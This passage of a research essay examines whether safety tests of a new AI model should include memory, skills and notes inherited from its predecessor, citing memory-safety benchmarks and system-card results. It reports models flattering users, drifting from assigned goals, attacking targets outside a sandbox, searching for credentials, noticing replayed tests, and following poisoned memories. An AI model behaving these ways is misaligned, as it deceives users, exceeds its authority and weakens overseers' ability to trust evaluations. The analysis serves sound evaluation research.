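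GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o on all three measures. Llama 4 let in irrelevant memories more than three times as often as Llama 3.3 and also deferred to users more. Grok 4.1 Fast let in irrelevant memories less often than Grok 4 but still deferred almost every time. So a newer model may resist the effects of the same memory store better, worse or about equally well, and a team can't predict which from its release date. The larger Claude and Gemini models let in fewer irrelevant memories than the smaller ones but were no better at resisting the user's beliefs.

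One row happens to resemble an upgrade, because Gemini 3 Pro read the benchmark's original memories, which its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented those memories to provoke failures, and Gemini 3 Pro had no memory store of its own for comparison.

GPT-5 was clearly safer than GPT-4o in the first round of *MemEvoBench*, the only round in which all models read the same memories. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 49% of the questions, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 67% to 85% for the other seven models. On the tasks, GPT-5 was unsafe in 65% of cases and GPT-4o in 82%, with the others between 64% and 85%. Small differences here mean little, because GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 74% in a second run of the same round. By the third round with biased feedback, GPT-5's unsafe rate had risen to 78% on questions and 87% on tasks.

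Neither GPT model was tested with an empty memory, so GPT-5 may have been safer to begin with, like Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are also old. GPT-5.2 was the safest model in *PersistBench*, but its successors could be better or worse.

A model that does well on one safety test may not do well on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no more than expected by chance. None of the benchmarks tested memory, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's resistance to flattery as evidence that it resists hostile text.

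### When one model continues another's work

Two experiments resemble an upgrade more closely because they replace the model partway through a job. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit while managing a simulated investment fund, but messages in the simulation urged them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually drifted from the profit goal, while newer models kept to it when they ran the fund from the start.

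After 30 steps, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

The GPT-5-mini result is the closest one here to a safety test of a successor, and it is reassuring. But GPT-5-mini struggled when the instructions were less explicit about selling existing shares. In a longer version where the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The other models mostly spent new money correctly but kept the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This looks more like failing to undo a bad decision than copying one, and it could also happen after an upgrade. The main test used ten runs per model and a single GPT-4o-mini history, given as a full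 transcript rather than a selected set of memories.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured working habits rather than safety. Partway through a series of shopping tasks, they gave Qwen3.5-27B the history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. With its own history, the larger model wrote about the budget and about checking its work more often than the smaller model did, but with the smaller model's history it did so almost as rarely as the smaller model.

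Task scores generally fell when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, even when the two models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. An agent that checks less is probably also less safe, although Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

Summarising the weaker model's history reduced this copying and raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, which was still below its score with its own history. But in the e-mail experiment, memory designs that relied on summaries tended to cause more violations. A summary may remove a predecessor's bad habits but also mix up facts about two people, so a team that summarises old state before an upgrade needs to test for both.

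### Will better training solve the problem?

Developers could train new models to recognise memories that are irrelevant, biased or out of date. This is at least possible, since GPT-5.2 misused memories less than GPT-4o and made better use of helpful ones. Across the 18 models in *PersistBench*, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to safety, so developers don't seem to face a strict trade-off between the two.

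But product developers also want models to rely on memory, and OpenAI's warm-start evaluations of ChatGPT measure whether the models do. A company that trains a model to use memory but doesn't test whether it misuses memory may get a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which failed to use a helpful memory only 4% of the time but deferred to the user's beliefs in every case.

Giving the model fewer memories doesn't solve this. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passed on only memories closely matching the question. At its strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero and flattery from 88% to 14%, but failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

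Training will probably help most with flattery and misplaced facts, because the model can often tell from the question that a memory shouldn't affect the answer. It should help less with expired permissions. If a note records only that a customer agreed to share her address, even a very capable model can't tell whether she agreed once or for good. It can ask her, but asking about every old permission would make it tiresome to use. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added memories of refusals, which made models safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

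Letting the model check and correct its memories seems more promising. With a correction tool and web search, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers to the *MemEvoBench* questions fell from 49% to 16%, and GPT-4o's fell from 89% to 59%. On the tasks, where the models had the correction tool but no web search, GPT-5's unsafe rate fell only from 65% to 54%. The models may have needed outside information to identify which memories were wrong.

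### Which stored item changed the action?

If an agent does something unsafe after a model upgrade, its developer needs to know whether the new model or a particular memory caused it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, argues that tests should trace an unsafe action back to the stored item behind it and to the step that made the item unsafe. The main reason given is that an item can be legitimate when an agent saves it and become unsafe when the agent later uses it more widely.

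At the ferry company, for example, model B might read the April note about the refund test while updating the publishing skill, and change the script to skip that test. If Ines later found the note and deleted it, the script would still skip the test. Blocking one bad release wouldn't fix the script either. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such copies, or on checking whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

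Running the task with empty memory can show that memory caused an action, but not which item did. To identify the item, a tester could repeat the task from the same frozen copy of the memory, with a different item removed each time. This takes many runs because the model's behaviour varies, and it can miss the cause if two items contain the same information or do harm only in combination.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built software that can narrow the search for unsafe memories. It examines the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations caused by memory in the medical office and 98% at the registrar, but judging by its overall scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms.

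Unsafe behaviour is harder to trace to its source if a model has rewritten the memories. *Rosetta Memory* warns that its own system could restate false or biased content in a more authoritative form and spread it to other models. A record of who wrote each item, when, and from what source would help, but reading the stored memories may still not reveal the problem. In each of two versions of another *MemHarmBench* test, Claude Haiku 5.5 made the attacker's choice in a later session six times, even though a check of its memory had found no rule favouring that choice.

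## Should safety testing before release include the inherited state?

Safety tests before release should include some inherited state when the developer is relying on a claim that its model can't do something dangerous and some customers probably have notes or skills that would help with that task. Otherwise, a thorough test without inherited state is probably good enough. No developer could test with every customer's inherited state, but the case for including some doesn't depend on that.

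### What an inability claim has to cover

An inability claim has to hold for the product people will use, with whatever they have stored in it. Write f(s) for the model's performance on the dangerous task when the product holds state s, and T for the level at which the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The claim is then:

f(s) < T for every state s that the product may hold

A cold-start test measures f for one state, the empty one. Developers usually go further and put effort into elicitation. Call the testers' best set-up e. The claim follows from a test on e if two things are true:

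1. f(e) < T
2. f(s) ≤ f(e) for every state s that the product may hold

The test measures only the first. The second is an assumption that the testers' set-up is at least as helpful as any customer's.

Suppose the threshold T is a 50% success rate, and the model scores 20% from a cold start and 35% after strong elicitation. If one customer's skill library raises the score to 55%, the claim is false. If the library raises it to 45%, the second condition fails but the claim is still true, because 45% is below T. The second condition is therefore stricter than necessary. The claim holds as long as no customer's state beats the testers' set-up by 15 points or more, which is the margin between the elicited score and T.

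OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's tests and safeguards, contains real examples of such margins. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. In biology, the Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI judged, based on four prediction tests, that Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't reach that level. The table shows the best reported score for each test.

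| What the model predicts | Best score | Indicative threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well altered virus shells package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells certain viruses enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus and a plasmid evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Better methods stored by a laboratory would have to raise the first score by 0.072 to reach the threshold, and the third by 0.30, so the first result gives less assurance that a model with a helpful store would stay below the threshold. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529 on the same test, so the newer model brought no improvement. Stored notes on method might help if the method limits the score, but they won't help much if the limit comes from the data. The thresholds are provisional and rest largely on expert judgement, and crossing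 one wouldn't necessarily change the overall decision.

Which inherited states a safety claim has to cover depends on whom the developer is worried about. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help for "novice" actors. A novice wouldn't have a virology laboratory's private notes, so a claim about novices doesn't have to cover what the model can do with them. But skills are portable files, and a novice can install any that an expert publishes, so the claim does have to cover published skills.

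Claims that a model *can* do something are much easier to establish than claims that it can't. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that finding holds even if a customer's old notes make the model perform worse on some machines. Warm-start testing matters for the remaining claims of inability, which for Astra are that it isn't Critical in biology and isn't High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

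### When is elicitation enough?

When a task depends on general skill and public knowledge, testers can give a model at least as much help as any customer's memory store would. They have experts, large computing budgets and access to versions of the model that don't refuse. As another form of elicitation, they can build a memory store to be as dangerous as possible. If a team of virologists with these resources can't get a model past some step, an amateur's notes are unlikely to do it.

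The assumption is much weaker when success depends on local knowledge, as it seemed to in the banking experiment. After months of feedback from one organisation's systems, an agent may have notes on which servers report success when a job has failed. Testers can't learn this in their laboratory, even with more skill and computing power.

OpenAI says its "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that changes such as more prompting, longer runs and "different forms of scaffolding" (another term for the harness) could bring out more. A lower bound is good evidence that a model can do something. To conclude that it can't, OpenAI must also judge how far the model's true capabilities could exceed that bound.

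OpenAI already corrects for one reason a test score might understate a model's ability. Astra often refuses biology questions that it may be able to answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above a threshold of 80%. Testing without inherited state could also lower a score, but testers can't make a similar adjustment for the notes a customer might have had.

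One result from Astra's hacking tests shows how such notes could help a model. OpenAI gave the model the description and patch for a known flaw in a browser component, and the model failed to build a working attack from them. It then remembered a different published flaw, used that to sketch a technique, and succeeded. OpenAI treats this as a reason to think the score is too high, because the model may have seen old flaws in training. That is sensible in a test of unaided skill, but a security team's skill library may hold worked examples like this, and a model that hadn't learned one in training could read it there.

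Even skilled testers can get different results for the same model. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning software with its strongest protections switched on. OpenAI's own staff saw Astra break into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's set-up had web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's had no public internet. The targets also differed, so the set-up may not be the main reason for the different results. Still, someone who read only Irregular's result would have underestimated Astra.

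A set-up that is expected to be stronger can also score lower. On the protein test in the table, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. On the cell-entry test, the version that doesn't refuse scored higher, 0.45 to 0.42. OpenAI reported the higher score for the protein test, which is the right way to support an inability claim. Evaluators could apply the same rule to inherited state by testing a few of the most relevant stores alongside the elicited set-up and using the highest result.

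*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, quotes results from Anthropic's biology exercise, in which teams worked on research scenarios with the model. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to particular products and tools instead of the model's ability. A group that had used the same tools for months would presumably have solved some of those problems and saved the solutions. It is unclear how much this would have raised the scores, because the model also often misjudged what was new or important.

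Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach the company's second biology threshold, but he doubts that the exercises used to test for this will detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' usual failures. If that happens inside one organisation, the solution may well be stored in its skill library, and the next model would inherit it.

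### The case against testing on inherited state

Testing a sample can't prove that the claim holds for every inherited state, because millions of people use these products and no two stores are alike. A sample of a thousand would leave almost all of them untested. Developers face the same limit with prompts and still test them. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, so testers can search the stores where one is most likely. If they find none in the stores most relevant to a task, the claim is better supported.

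Most stores are irrelevant to dangerous tasks. A record of someone's favourite restaurants, for example, won't help a model attack a power station. A random sample of users would therefore be a poor choice for an inability test, because it would show an average effect close to zero and miss the few stores that matter. But relevance isn't always obvious, because much of what makes an agent good at long, dangerous tasks is ordinary competence, such as keeping track of what it has already tried. In the customer-service experiments with Recuris, a checklist helped more than the skills did, and a checklist would look harmless in any search for hazardous content.

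Another objection is that stores change every day, so a test describes something that no longer exists by the time the model is released. Testers can freeze a copy to test, but the real store keeps growing, and OpenAI has evidence that this growth can matter. In tests of dots, its always-on agents, each agent completed a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one in the same environment. With five tasks in between, OpenAI's checks flagged 8.6% of samples, mostly for moderate problems such as carrying information from one task into another. With ten, they flagged 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe. The tests measured whether the agents kept within their authority, so they don't show that ability grows at the same rate, but they suggest that a result from release day should be treated as valid only for a limited time.

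Privacy is a serious obstacle. A useful memory store is full of details about someone's health, work and relationships, and the person didn't save them so that a company could test a model's hacking skills. Developers have partial solutions. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and it tests dots' safety reviewer on requests from its own employees. Removing identifying details works less well for a security team's skills, because the dangerous part may be a description of the team's own network. In that case, the customer could run the test and send back only the scores. A developer could also pay people to build up realistic stores, but these would lack the long history that makes real ones valuable.

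Warm-start tests may be unnecessary if worst-case elicitation already does better than any store in use, as it probably does for some tasks. For those tasks, the test would only give the developer evidence that it was right to assume its elicitation is stronger. That evidence is still useful, because the claim that the model lacks an ability depends on this assumption, and nobody can confirm it from the elicited score alone. A developer could compare its best set-up with a handful of real skill libraries on harmless tasks that need similar abilities. If its own set-up won every time, it could reasonably rely on elicitation for that kind of work and stop collecting stores.

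A developer might also answer that it relies on safeguards, so a somewhat more capable model in a few customers' hands is acceptable. OpenAI put Astra on general release even though it reached the Critical level for hacking, because the company judged its monitoring, refusals and access controls sufficient. This argument has some merit where the safeguards are strong and work regardless of what a customer has stored, but developers then need to test the safeguards with stored material in place. OpenAI has compared its blocking system in two harnesses. The system blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming in both, and 87.5% of high-risk hacking with dots compared with 85% in the baseline. OpenAI doesn't mention also varying what the agent remembered.

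None of these replies shows that inherited state makes a model much better at dangerous work. The measured gains come from tasks like customer service and spreadsheet work. The case for testing is that the gains could carry over to dangerous work, and that a few well-chosen tests are a small burden compared with the harm from a wrong decision to release.

### Where inherited state matters most

Security teams' skill libraries hold scripts, records of past break-ins and procedures for testing defences. All of this is legitimate, but much of it is equally useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. So the customers whose saved material could help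 most with dangerous tasks are also among those who can get Mythos.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw. With the access that vetted defenders receive, it completed 92%. The underlying model is the same, so most of the difference comes from fewer refusals. A vetted customer's skill library would therefore be combined with nearly all of the model's capabilities. Someone who stole the library, or an employee's account, would gain that combination. OpenAI includes compromised accounts of trusted users in the threats it plans for.

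AI companies' own research agents are the other strong candidate for testing with inherited state. An agent that has helped with a company's experiments for a year may have notes on its code, failed ideas and hardware faults that no outside tester has. One of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement uses 41 real bugs from the company's internal research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, below the level that would suggest High capability. OpenAI doesn't mention whether Astra had notes from earlier debugging in the same code. If it didn't, the score may underestimate how well an agent with such notes would do, because bugs are often easier to find in a system the agent has debugged before.

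The test would also have to avoid giving away the answers. An internal agent's notes might describe the same bugs that are in the test, and the agent could then score well just by having read them. A fair comparison would use only notes written before each bug appeared.

For research agents, measuring real work is an alternative to warm-start testing. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast. Such an estimate includes the effect of the notes, tools and habits the company has built up, but can't separate it from the effect of the model. It is also available only after people have used the model, which is late for deciding whether to use it.

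Biology laboratories are a harder case. Their agents' notes may contain practical knowledge, and OpenAI believes the lack of such knowledge is a main obstacle for novices. But laboratories employ people who already have the knowledge, so the notes add little to what those people could do anyway. The greater danger is that the notes reach someone without training.

A warm-start test for dangerous abilities is hardly worth the effort when the inherited state is an ordinary user's ChatGPT memories. Flattery and private facts brought up in the wrong context are much more realistic concerns, and developers should test for both using ordinary users' memories.

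### What OpenAI tests with old material in place

OpenAI has run one very large test that comes close to what a warm-start test of a new model should be. Its purpose was to predict how often Astra would misbehave when OpenAI's own staff used it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI describes the procedure:

1. Take past tasks from employees' use of Codex for which the earlier conversation and the state of the workspace can be recovered.
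2. Keep the conversation so far exactly as it was. Several different models had produced the original work.
3. Have the new model write the next turn, using the real Codex harness. A language model imitates the tools' responses and can run code in a reconstructed workspace.
4. Have the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, do the same from the same point.
5. Use an automated monitor to rate any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

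Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra also had fewer minor flags, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

In this test, a new model read work that other models had left behind on real projects, at a scale large enough to reveal even rare failures. This shows that such tests are practical, at least for a company testing on its own employees' work. OpenAI warns that internal use differs from outside use. Because both models continued from the same history, the test shows which one behaves better with old material, but not how much that material changed either model's behaviour. Measuring that would require a third run with the history removed.

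In its reasoning, Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Evidently, the model sometimes recognizes replayed conversations as tests. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

The tests of dangerous ability started differently. For the attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI gave Astra the standard Codex harness, the target's source code and a few common tools. Its experts could supervise but not contribute knowledge or ideas, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone. OpenAI notes that most such research today is a joint effort with a human. Adding a security team's library would bring back much of the help that this test excluded.

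The table compares the starting points of three of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | What Astra starts with | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on a browser and operating system | Source code and common tools, no expert advice | Dangerous ability |
| Replay of Codex tasks | Earlier conversations and workspaces from several models | Misaligned behaviour |
| Chained tasks for dots | The results of earlier tasks in the same environment | Keeping within its authority |

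OpenAI's account of its capability tests doesn't mention a memory store or skill library, but the tests may still have included one. The company writes that it used "scaffolding and prompting where relevant", which could cover stored skills, and it keeps some details in internal reports. Future system cards could state in one sentence whether the tested model had any accumulated memory or skills, and which model or person wrote them.

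The dots appendix, which OpenAI added on 29 September, shows the difference between the two kinds of testing. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working across days and tasks. OpenAI considered that this persistence could affect alignment and ran many new alignment tests. Its assessment of the dots' abilities consists of two short entries, on biology and cybersecurity, which both refer back to Astra's results. Relying on those results is reasonable for cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the highest level, but less convincing for biology, because staying below Critical could in principle depend on what a persistent agent has gathered.

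### Does a standing instruction belong in the test?

Behavioural tests provide some of the strongest evidence that tests should report stored text. In work for the same card, UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A single line in a project's instruction file could make a similar difference, and testing with only one version of the file would give a misleading picture of how the model behaves for customers who have the other.

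The effect of a standing instruction can also change with the model. OpenAI tested its agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer Astra, which mostly behaved well without it. A company relying on measurements from Sol would have greatly overestimated the policy's benefit for Astra, though it would still have been right to keep the policy.

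### What counts as the model's own ability?

Whether inherited state counts can depend on how a threshold is worded. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". Suppose a future model can do one of these only by using a skill that a human expert wrote last year. Nobody intervenes during the attack, but a person supplied the crucial step beforehand, so it is unclear whether the model meets the threshold.

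On a strict reading, an ability that depends on an inherited skill isn't the model's own, and the model stays below the threshold. The harm to a victim would be the same either way. If the previous model wrote the skill by itself, the argument for leaving it out is even weaker, since no human contributed. A framework could avoid the problem by setting its threshold for the model together with whatever users are likely to give it, but the result would then depend on a forecast about users, which is harder to check than a test score.

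OpenAI warns that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful, and it already assesses the risk of entire campaigns. Stored notes are a natural way for an agent to carry such a plan from one session to the next, so capability tests that begin with an empty store are a poor way to measure this threat.

### What leads a developer to test again?

In practice, releases lead to new safety documents. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and others for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The appendix on dots shows that a new product can also lead to a new safety document, even when the model inside it is unchanged. This is relevant to inherited state because it means OpenAI accepts that the software around a model can require new tests.

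A customer can add skills to the store for a year without any new release of the model or the product, and nothing in that process would naturally prompt the developer to check the store again. The next upgrade is the obvious time to do so, since the developer is running tests anyway and a new model is about to use the accumulated material.

Anthropic sometimes judges a new model partly by comparison with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with larger models, alongside tests of Sonnet itself. This approach avoids repeating work, and it's sound as long as the two models respond similarly to whatever customers have stored.

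A new model that scores lower than an already assessed model from a cold start, without inherited memory or skills, may still be more dangerous when given a customer's library. Suppose the danger threshold is 46%, and the assessed model scores 40% from a cold start and 44% with the library. The new model scores only 38% from a cold start, but if it uses the library better and reaches 48%, it exceeds the threshold. Experiments on skills have found that two models can gain very different amounts from the same library. When the result is close, a comparison of cold-start scores therefore needs at least a few warm-start scores, measured with the library, to back it up.

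### Treating memory as its own safety boundary

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, would go beyond adding memory to a model's tests. They argue that developers should treat memory as "a first-class safety boundary", with its own integrity checks and access controls. They worry that memory can become "silently authoritative". Something from a passing conversation can be stored and the model then treats it as established knowledge in later sessions, so a temporary mistake becomes permanent.

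Kasneci and Kasneci want developers to assess safety over whole sequences of interaction, because a system can pass every single-turn test and still gradually become unsafe over many sessions. They also want a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to include measurements over time under realistic working conditions. If a sequence starts to look dangerous, they suggest, among other responses, suspending updates to the stored state. They present this as a perspective, without experiments of their own, and don't claim to know how common such failures are.

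For a model upgrade, the idea is attractive because it would make someone responsible for knowing who can write to the store, where each item came from and when it last changed. Changes to the store, such as a large import of skills or a new source with write access, could then trigger a new assessment even if the model had not changed. Tighter control would also make an inability claim easier to support, because there would be fewer states the product could hold. A vendor that lets agents load only approved skills has far fewer cases to consider than one that lets them install anything from the web.

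Access controls protect much better against planted instructions than against an increase in ability. A security team's library can be accurate, properly approved and free of tampering, and still push a new model past a threshold it stayed below when tested without the library. The library would pass every integrity check, and only running the model with it would reveal the problem.

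## What would a test on inherited state need?

A test on inherited state would need frozen copies of realistic stores, at least five comparisons, several hundred tasks spread over dozens of stores, and decision rules set in advance. This is a proposal based on the evidence so far. Researchers have used most of the parts separately, usually for other purposes, but the combination appears to be untried.

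### List what persists and who wrote it

The tester first lists everything the new model will receive. At the ferry company, that means the instruction file, A's notes, the publishing skill with its script, and any saved conversations. For each item, the tester records who wrote it, when it last changed, what it was based on, and whether the new model can edit it.

Some platforms already keep much of this information. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps memory in stores. *Using agent memory* describes each store as a folder of text files in which every change creates a saved version linked to the session that made it. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. A team should also record which model ran each session, because sessions from before and after an upgrade may otherwise look alike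 in the log.

### Where to get the stores

There are four practical sources, and each has a different weakness.

| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies from users who agree | Real contents, including real mistakes | Private details, and volunteers may differ from other users |
| Staff use | Long histories in workspaces the company can rebuild | Staff work differently from customers |
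| Synthetic histories | The tester knows every fact and can score answers exactly | Scripted facts are tidier than real ones |
| Stores the old model builds on set tasks | The tester can build as many as needed | Short histories that cover only the chosen tasks |

OpenAI has set a precedent for using real users' material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details. To predict how a new model would behave after release, the researchers had it continue these conversations, as in OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks for Astra.

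They left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files. A developer that followed the same rules would miss the security teams and coding projects whose stores matter most to an inability claim. It would therefore need separate agreements with some of those customers.

Their largest error suggests that a tester who copies a model's notes but not the workspace around them could get a badly wrong answer. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools whose state is hard to recreate. Whether GPT-5.4 was continuing GPT-5.2's conversations or its own mattered much less. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

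For most measurements, it is probably best to use stores that the old model builds while doing tasks set by the tester, because the tester can produce many of them and knows what went into them. The tester can then use a few stores from real use to check whether the results hold outside the laboratory. If the test is meant to support a claim that the new model cannot do a dangerous task, those real stores should be the ones most likely to help with that task.

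### Check that the stores don't hold the answers

If a store contains the answers to the test, the model will look more capable than it is. Tablan and colleagues discuss this objection to their banking experiment, which repeated the same tasks. They reply that the notes are rules about situations and also helped a different model, but neither point shows that the notes would help with new kinds of request.

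A tester can reduce the problem in three steps:

1. Before building any store, divide the tasks into some for building and others for testing. Keep near-duplicates, such as two bugs in the same file, on the same side.
2. Search the finished stores for names, codes and passages from the test answers. This is easiest with random codes like those of Goyal and Ray, because a code can't appear in a store by coincidence.
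3. Give a model the store and the task description, but no tools or working environment, and ask for the answer. If it succeeds, and fails without the store, the store probably contains the answer.

The tester should remove from the stores only solutions to the test's own targets, which a real customer wouldn't have. If a security team's library has a working script for a common step in a break-in, the script should stay, because the test should measure that kind of help.

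### Freeze the stores, then let the model write

The tester next copies each store, including the skills, instruction files and search index, and makes the copy read-only. Goyal and Ray gave every store a checksum, a short code that changes if the contents change. Tablan and colleagues gave the reading model a read-only login and only the search tool. They checked the number of notes and the time of the last write before and after each run. Anthropic's Managed Agents blocks all writes to a read-only store, but the tester has to choose that setting because stores are writable by default.

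Each task should start in a clean context. Anthropic warns that accumulated context can otherwise carry over between test runs. The harness should also stay the same throughout. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which tests models with memory on and off, compares two models only when both run in the same harness, to avoid mistaking a difference between harnesses for one between models.

A read-only store makes the task slightly unrealistic, since a model that tends to save notes may waste time on failed attempts. During a conversation, Tablan and colleagues' harness acknowledged attempts to write but saved nothing. A tester could do the same throughout the frozen phase.

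In a second phase, the model may write to the store, as it will in the product. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same frozen store, and the tester varies the order of the tasks between runs, as *AgentStream* (2026) did with three orders of the same task set. Tablan and colleagues suggest a useful measure for this phase, the hold rate, which is the chance that a model solves a task again after solving it on the previous attempt. Sonnet's hold rate was 83% while it was learning from corrections, but it was 70% without memory because Sonnet solves some tasks reliably anyway. Only the 13-point difference is therefore evidence that it retained what it learned.

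At the end of this phase, the tester freezes the changed stores and repeats the safety tests on them. This could catch a case like model B copying the April note about the refund test into the publishing skill.

### Five conditions and a threshold

Imagine a developer that treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. Model A is in the product and model B is about to replace it. The developer tests both, with these invented results:

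| Model | What it starts with | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, the old model | No memory or skills | 25% |
| A, the old model | Its own store | 38% |
| B, the new model | No memory or skills | 40% |
| B, the new model | The store inherited from A | 52% |
| B, the new model | Its own store | 60% |

B scores 40% in a cold-start test, well below the threshold, and passes. With the inherited store, it scores 52% and fails. A scored below the threshold in both of its tests, so the developer could reasonably have released it on a claim of inability and might expect to do the same with B.

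The other comparisons answer different questions:

- **What does the inherited store do for B?** It adds 52 − 40 = 12 points.
- **How much does the product improve for existing users?** They go from A with its store to B with the same store, a gain of 52 − 38 = 14 points.
- **How much does it appear to improve from a cold start?** The gain is 40 − 25 = 15 points.
- **How much of its own-store performance does B keep?** If the chance of succeeding by luck is zero, the retained ratio is 52 ÷ 60 = 0.87.
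- **Does B gain more from the store than A did?** No. B gains 12 points and A gained 38 − 25 = 13.

The cold-start comparison gets the size of the upgrade almost right, 15 points against 14, because the store raises both models' scores by about the same amount and its effect nearly cancels out in the subtraction. The store still matters for a danger threshold, which applies to the score itself, where the 12 points don't cancel. A developer who looked only at the size of the upgrade could easily conclude that the store doesn't matter.

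B is also over the threshold with its own store, at 60%. It could therefore cross the threshold even for a customer who starts with no notes, after working for them for a while. With inheritance, B is over the threshold for some customers on the first day.

The tester has to define "its own store". Goyal and Ray gave both models the same history to summarise, so their comparison isolates how well each model writes. Tablan and colleagues let each model attempt the tasks itself, so a stronger model also had more successes to write about. The first design is better for deciding whether to rebuild old notes, and the second is closer to what a customer will have after using B for some time.

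### Remove the old instructions

In a sixth condition, the tester gives B the inherited notes and skills but removes instructions that someone wrote to correct A's faults, keeping local facts such as the command that starts the payment database. If B completes 55% of the break-ins, the old corrections had lowered its score by three percentage points. Removing them would make the product more useful, but it would also take B further over the threshold. An inability claim therefore has to cover this condition too.

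### Controls that help explain a result

Simply having a memory can change a model's behaviour. Managed Agents adds a description of each attached store to the system prompt, so even a model with an empty store reads text that a model without one doesn't. In the Recuris study, Yu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the package they had developed with a neutral starting version in the same harness. The neutral version made no measurable difference on four models, so they could attribute the later gains to the package's learned content. A tester could likewise run B with a store containing only a few harmless, irrelevant notes.

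*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, May 2026) adds further controls. It has 180 tasks across six kinds of work, such as debugging code and processing documents, grouped into families of six that share an underlying procedure. An agent attempts three tasks in each family, and a separate model call turns the records and test results into a library of skills. The library is then read-only for the other three tasks, which hide the need for the skill in a broader request, offer a tempting shortcut, or require several skills together. Each kind of work starts with a fresh library, so nothing can carry over from one to another.

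| Control | What the agent has | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skills | No memory of earlier tasks | What the model can do alone |
| Raw trajectories | Condensed records of earlier attempts | Whether writing skills lost useful detail |
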